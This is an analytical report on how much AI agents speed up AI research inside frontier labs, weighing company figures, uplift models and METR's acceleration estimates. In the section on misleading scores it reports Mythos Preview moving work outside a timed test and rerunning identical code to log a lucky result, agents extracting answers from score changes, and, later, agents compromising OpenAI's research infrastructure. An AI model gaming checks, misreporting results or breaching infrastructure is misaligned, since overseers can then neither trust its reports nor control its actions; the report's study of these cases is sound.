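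More experiments do not bring proportionally larger improvements. One of the best changes, a different algorithm for updating the model during training, raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% (interval 0.03% to 0.09%). Small gains are normal in such a mature product. On that metric, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the changes people had launched over six months, so a typical agent improvement was only slightly better than a typical human one. Wang and colleagues report that the team can now launch far more improvements, but do not give a count.

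Engineers had spent several months adjusting the settings that define what the model is rewarded for, without finding a combination that improved both of their main metrics. The agents found one in two weeks. They also made training eight times as fast without hurting the live results, which shortens every later experiment on that model. This speedup was much larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because YouTube's system had received less attention. Its engineers had often left training settings alone because tuning them took too long.

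Meta (2026) reports that three engineers, using an agent that runs experiments on the company's ad-ranking models, proposed improvements for eight models. This used to take two engineers per model, so 3 people did the work of 16, a parallel uplift of about 5.3 on this kind of work. The agent starts a training job, shuts down while it runs and resumes when it ends, even overnight. Engineers still approve the plan and the computing budget. The uplift figure comes from early users and counts proposals, some of which may not have become improvements in the product.

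These systems may suit automated optimisation unusually well. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes a similar system and argues that how fast people iterate increasingly limits such work more than training compute does. A company with little spare compute would gain less from agents that propose more experiments.

### When a better score is misleading

An agent can improve its score without improving the product. In Anthropic's training test, Mythos Preview sometimes moved almost all the calculations outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded those attempts from its results.

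Wen and colleagues found several tricks of this kind, none of which they had predicted. On the maths problems, an agent ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer, because it was often correct. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the right answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Someone therefore has to inspect the winning changes, which uses up some of the human time that the loop saved.

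An automated optimisation loop can also record a lucky measurement as an improvement. During another optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58.

The risk of accepting a useless change by chance grows with the number of attempts. If a loop accepts any change that scores at least two standard deviations better than before, about 16 out of 700 useless changes will pass. Karpathy's 20 changes probably did not all pass by luck, because together they also sped up a larger model. Repeating the test on new data or at a larger scale catches many such errors but takes time and computing power.

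An automated loop doesn't help much when tests are too slow. If a trial with users takes two weeks and people need two days between trials, removing those two days shortens the cycle from 16 days to 14. A quick substitute test helps only if it predicts the result of the slow one. At YouTube, some changes looked promising on past data but failed with users, so the fast loop uses live results to avoid repeating those failures.

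Many goals have no reliable score, such as asking a worthwhile research question or producing a design that will be easy to maintain in three years. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in their field is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. A developer who uses AI agents may therefore gain more from hiring someone who can write a trustworthy test than from hiring another programmer.

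METR found the same divide in Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), METR found the model especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback, but below expert level on those that needed the most judgment. METR also thinks much AI research provides less feedback than these tests, and at a higher cost. Anthropic did not run its own automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Even so, it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

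## What do AI companies' own records show?

The companies that build AI models are among the heaviest users of coding agents, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how AI affects their own research. These figures cover newer tools and often harder work than the trials with outside developers. But each company decided what to count and publish, and none had a control group to show what the same people would have achieved without AI.

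The figures describe inputs, activity or results. Inputs are what a company puts into the work, such as how much AI its staff use. Activity is what people and agents do, such as writing code and running experiments. Results are improvements in the product or in how fast it improves.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May | The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October | AI wrote over 75% of production code |
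| Activity | Engineers each merged 8 times as much code | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October | 88% of code changes still needed human help |
| Results | AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace in April | Many staff had the impression in September that research was faster | No significant speed-up as of October |

OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as outputs in its November report. They fit better under activity, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without getting a better model.

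### How much AI do researchers use?

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000, at the prices outside customers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fourfold rise fits the growth rate described in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

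These prices allow a rough comparison with hiring. Over 230 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $550,000 a year. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, adding that much AI raises the cost per engineer to $800,000, or 3.2 times as much. Spending the same money on 3.2 times the staff would multiply effective labour by 1.8 to 2.5, using the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.8 for λ. The AI would therefore need to provide a serial uplift of at least 1.8 to 2.5 to be the better buy.

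AI probably has to accomplish less at OpenAI to justify its cost. OpenAI's researchers are likely to cost more than $250,000, and The Rundown AI points out that list prices don't show what the company pays to run its own models. But a developer buying the same amount of AI from OpenAI has to pay close to the list price.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October.

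Agent-workdays count the hours that agents run, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 extra colleagues. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours logs two workdays, though a person might have checked the run for only a few minutes every hour. Failed attempts count as much as successful ones. The total also includes helpers that other agents launch, and such helpers often added little speed in the experiments described earlier.

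The amount of text AI generates is an even worse measure of progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Few researchers had relied heavily on agents in November, so almost any regular use would have produced a very large increase.

### What can agents finish without help?

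Success rates are a better measure of what this usage achieves than running time. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of delegated tasks its agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

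The time saved at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 20 minutes on instructions and checks, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 46%, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, which is a task speed-up of about 1.5. The table applies the same calculation to OpenAI's other success rates, as if every task took three hours by hand.

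| Work | Success rate | Speed-up with 20 minutes of human time | Speed-up with 60 minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Code for running finished models | 25% | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.11 | 1.84 |

If instructions and checks take an hour, delegating the task saves time only when the agent succeeds in more than a third of attempts. On these assumptions, the improvement between March and October could have changed delegation from losing time to saving it for many tasks.

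The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher can often rescue a failing attempt instead of starting again. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. But the example is too optimistic in assuming that the researcher notices every failure.

The rise in success rates may not be entirely due to better agents. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents do worse on those tasks, the true success rates were lower than reported.

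OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone, so the human direction evidently matters a lot.

### More experiments and fewer questions

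In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. This measure reflects the iteration cycle more closely than a count of code does. However, OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, which might have let researchers run more experiments even without help from AI.

OpenAI also classified its agents' text output by type of work. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, that work had grown further, and technical help and monitoring had also grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

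The growth in technical help may have shortened the cycle most directly. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal help channels declined, and as far as the company knows, they did not move to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Like the engineer at Itaú, these researchers probably spend less time waiting for colleagues' answers, but OpenAI has not said how many hours this saves.

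Agents can also slow a company down in ways that usage figures don't measure. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, and teams had to rebuild their workflows under stricter security.

### How much research does Claude lead?

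Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%.

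IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and other internal documents for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take.

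If the tasks Claude led, a 26% share, needed no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, then by Amdahl's law the speedup would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times. The actual speedup is reduced by the time people spend supervising those tasks and increased by the help AI gives with most of the others.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. A task counts as AI-led only once Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of many tasks rose from just below that threshold to just above it, the index would rise sharply even though the staff's work had barely changed.

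### Eight times as much code per engineer

Anthropic's best-known figure is the eightfold rise in code per engineer, but *When AI builds itself* gives two baselines for it. The introduction compares current output with the average for 2021 to 2025, while the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024.

Which baseline Anthropic used makes fairly little difference. By Kwa's account, output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of 2025 had been that high, the five-year average would be only 1.3 times the 2021–2024 level, and eight times that average would be 10.4 times the 2021–2024 level. The rise since 2024 is therefore between 8 and about 10 times.

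Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. If the share were exactly 80%, people would have written 1.6 times as much code as they did before AI, because the total was eight times as large and they would have written 20% of it. That seems unlikely at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Claude's share was probably well above 80%, unless some of its code was recorded as written by people.

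Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the time of the report. Some of the code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Like the dashboard described earlier, the fixes were probably worth much less than the time they would have taken by hand.

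### From lines of code to serial uplift

Kwa tries to work out what eight times the code means for a researcher's whole output. The model assumes that research value comes from combining code with other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them:

value = code^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If they produce M times as much code and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of M^β. If they spent half their time on coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, the serial uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

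The uplift estimate depends heavily on β, the share of their time researchers spent on coding. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but is quite unsure about it. The uplift would be 1.87 if researchers had spent only 30% of their time on coding, and 4.29 if they had spent 70%.

AI may also use more lines of code than a person to do the same job. Kwa tries assuming 1.83 times as many, a figure from METR's early-2025 trial. Useful code would then have risen about 4.4 times (8/1.83), and the uplift would be about 2.1 (√4.4). Kwa calls the 1.83 "sketchy" because it rests on ten developers who used older tools. The trial's confidence interval for that figure was 1.22 to 2.57, which would put the uplift between 1.76 and 2.56.

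Wordier AI code is unlikely to explain most of the rise in code. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and Kwa doubts that newer models are much wordier than the ones they replaced.

#### Why substitution hardly matters

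The simple formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Here σ measures how easily code can replace other research work. When σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work, and when σ is high, extra code can largely replace that work.

One might expect σ to change the answer a lot. It doesn't, because the amount of code people produce already reflects how useful they find it. If extra code is hard to use, researchers spend less of their time on coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive, and the hours they save go into other work. If extra code is easy to use, researchers spend most of their time on coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce eight times as much. The uplift comes out nearly the same either way:

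| σ | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent on coding | Serial uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In general, if AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, the uplift U and the rise in code M are:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

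M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For σ = 2 and β = 0.5, these reduce to U = (g + 1)/2 and M = g²/U. Setting M to 8 gives g ≈ 4.8 and an uplift of about 2.91, as in the table.

The match is so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to M = 8. With M at 4.4, after the correction for wordiness, the uplift falls from about 2.22 at σ = 0.5 to about 1.97 at σ = 2. That change is still small compared with the effect of β.

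#### Low-value code and the number of contributors

Kwa also considers the case where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. This lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The inference depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. If they write extra code because it has become fun, or because colleagues notice it, the eightfold rise overstates the value of the added code. Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a tool that draws a diagram of every task in a project. Suppose AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and, after correcting for that, half of it has almost no value. Useful code would then have risen only 2.67-fold, and the uplift would be 1.63.

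Kwa argues that such code must have some value. Most people at METR get a speed-up of less than 25 times on it, so if they choose it over normal work, it should be worth at least 4% as much as core code that would take as long to write by hand. This minimum is very low, and it again assumes that people choose sensibly.

The average also depends on how many people are counted. Anthropic divides the code by its active contributors, meaning everyone who has written any in the past twelve months. Suppose 100 engineers each write 100 lines a day and 50 other employees each write two. The average is 67 lines. If the 50 stop writing code, the average rises to 100 once they drop out of the twelve-month count. That is about 1.5 times as much, though nobody works any faster. Kwa considers such a change unlikely. AI could also have led more salespeople and managers to start writing code, and the average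 would then understate the gain for engineers.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

A serial uplift of about 2 from coding help alone seems easier to defend than 2.5. With Kwa's correction for wordiness, the simple model gives about 2.1, and the version that includes unimportant code gives between 1.84 and 2.08. If OpenAI's researchers gain about as much, the earlier cost comparison suggests that AI use at their level would be roughly as good value for money as hiring, even at list prices.

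### What staff think the help is worth

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude most of the work people did only because they had AI, which inflates such estimates.

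Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI than without it. A fourfold gain would be well above Kwa's estimate. The poll covers more than coding, which may explain some of the gap, but people have overestimated their gains from AI before, as METR's first trial found.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited an earlier staff survey as part of an argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer choices and Anthropic's framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.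 Asking 130 people reduces the effect of any one answer, but it does not help if most of them overestimate.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents' parallel uplift is 10/6, or about 1.67. For λ between 0.5 and 0.8, that equals a serial uplift of only 1.3 to 1.5.

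People who believed that AI doubled their speed should have accepted a larger cut, of 58% to 75%, because a serial uplift of 2 corresponds to a parallel uplift of 2.4 to 4. Respondents may have been reluctant to lose colleagues, or may have assumed they would keep their older AI tools if they turned down the frontier agents. But the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on the higher estimates, especially since OpenAI's staff had newer agents than Anthropic's staff did in March.

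### How the companies judge their overall pace

Anthropic's own conclusion in April 2026 was more modest than the results of its staff poll. According to Kwa, the company wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress, and that most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa thinks this is compatible with a serial uplift above 2, since progress also depends on compute. Anthropic has not published how it reached its conclusion, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in an outside assessment of the company that autumn.

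Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

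The test shows improvement between models, but it does not show that the model has better judgment in general, because it used only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. A model that could warn a researcher about even some of these bad choices would save whole cycles, rather than just shortening each one.

People at OpenAI describe a similar division of labour, though it may be changing. In interviews for the November report, they criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said the Codex agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" in keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

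In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon shows that code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from nearly 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

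That 88% shows how rarely the agents work alone, but not how much time they save. A change counts as needing human help whether the engineer's time on it fell from five hours to ten minutes of guidance or barely fell at all.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often or several versions of one model.

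The two accounts could both be true. AI could be doing much of the work at a lab whose progress has stayed on its old trend, if that progress would otherwise have slowed. The lab may also have sped up since October. But the October report is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, because it compared the lab's progress with its past record.

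## Has progress in AI itself sped up, and is AI the cause?

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress as of October 2026, but METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but did provide free use of its models.

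METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR had not expected a large effect. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

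### How METR measured progress

The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch index estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit this formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near the top, so a gain in ability that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on one benchmark raises it only from 95% to 98% on an easier one with the same a. On the resulting scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) almost 159.

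In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

Those assumptions matter more as models approach full marks. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 95% to 98%. If the last few questions are only slightly harder than the rest, a small gain in ability is enough. If they are much harder, the model must have improved a lot. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Saturated benchmarks can therefore hide a speed-up as well as exaggerate one. METR has had similar trouble with its own tests of public models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)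 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its models improved less after October 2025 than the index suggests, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores overstate their models' ability, and including them distorts the comparison.

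*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic tunes its models less. It suggests that the company may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent tests.

### A lasting change or a single jump?

Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A larger model could produce such a jump, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If that explains the jump, the pace might later fall back.

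Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models with METR, which could then date each model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. The newer unreleased models also scored well, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9.

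The data may also fit a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this fit well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks the models that share a date are versions of the same underlying model. If so, METR's chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

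The later increase could also look larger because, as METR notes, Anthropic went through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. By dprkay's reading, AECI scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year, progress would have sped up by a factor of only 1.45.

| Analysis | Anthropic's progress compared with its earlier rate |
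|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay | A jump at Mythos Preview, then 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

On the published evidence, the most reasonable estimate seems to be that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2. This estimate applies to tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade, which are also the tasks where automated optimisation works best. METR itself calls the link between these tasks and broader ability uncertain. If models are improving more slowly at judging which experiment to run, AECI would mostly not reflect that.

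### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other factors would account for 0.18. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

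The interviews suggest that AI might have sped up the work by making it faster to test ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but with AI they test far more. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer in October was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so AI presumably had most of its effect by helping researchers rather than replacing them.

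#### More staff

For a developer choosing between AI and hiring, the most important rival explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic had more people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR, which had seen the headcount data, evidently disagreed, because it guessed that hiring and all other non-AI causes combined accounted for only about 20% of the speed-up. That estimate does not separate hiring from the other causes.

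Hiring can explain a speed-up only if the staff has grown faster than before, because its earlier growth already contributed to the old rate of progress. Cotra assumes that the staff has kept growing at roughly its old rate, in which case hiring explains almost none of the change.

Even unusually fast hiring would probably not be enough. Greenblatt has proposed a simple model of how software progress, meaning better methods rather than more training compute, depends on labour and experiment compute:

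pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose Anthropic's research staff grew to twice the size it would have reached at its old growth rate. With the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.8 for λ, effective labour would be 1.41 to 1.74 times as large, and software progress 1.21 to 1.36 times as fast. To double the pace by hiring alone, the company would need about 5 to 12 times the staff. Hiring could explain a meaningful part of the speed-up, but it's unlikely to be the main cause unless something else grew with it.

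#### More experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Tadepalli points out that this leaves out experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand experiment compute by about K times too. In Greenblatt's model, the pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with AI accounting for 55% of the increase and the extra compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same way gives AI 44% and compute 36%, with 20% left for other causes.

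The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. If the cost rises steeply, the company would add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute before AI's share of the credit reached 80%. The argument is weaker on the expansion itself, which Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of its experiment compute.

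The two shares also measure different things. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra compute without AI, so AI could be the underlying cause of all 80%. A developer that buys the same tools but no extra compute should expect a smaller speed-up. In this model, a speed-up of 1.72 with matching compute would fall to about 1.35 without it.

The case against AI as the main cause is stronger when compute is considered along with hiring. If staff and experiment compute both doubled relative to their old trends, software progress in the model would be 1.65 to 1.85 times as fast without any help from AI.

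Even complete records might not be enough to assign AI a single share of the speedup, because the effects of these causes multiply. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and extra staff and compute alone would make it 1.3 times as fast. Together they would make it 1.95 times as fast. AI accounts for 53% of the increase if one counts its effect first, but 68% if one counts it last.

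#### A delayed gain from reasoning training

Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from a change in training that had already sped up OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's scores show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether the same effect simply reached Anthropic later.

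This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, and the finding that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. It is less clear why a one-time change in training would keep models improving at the faster rate a year later, although OpenAI's scores did so after 2024.

Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of capability and did not find it in the one based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings. Scores on an index can therefore rise faster partly because developers have become better at training models for the kinds of tasks it contains.

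### What readers cannot check

METR saw more evidence on these causes than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, they also covered METR's reasons for believing that AI is causing most of the current speed-up. Readers therefore cannot check the 80% figure, which matters most for the choice between AI and staff.

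Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain.

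METR kept control of its conclusions, so its judgment is more credible than the company's own. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

#### Below two, or about two?

Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

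The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered an overall factor above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, since nobody can measure such a factor precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

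The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

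METR's later figure of 1.9 compares progress now with progress in the past, while the August statement compares research with and without AI, so the figure is not a direct check on the statement. If AI supplies 80% of the speed-up, progress without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would make it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). The true factor could be higher, because progress without AI might have slowed as good ideas became harder to find.

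### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second line of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which the company published in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a late start on reasoning training could not by itself explain a change in the loss.

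In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, loss fell more in the six months after the break than in the three years before it.

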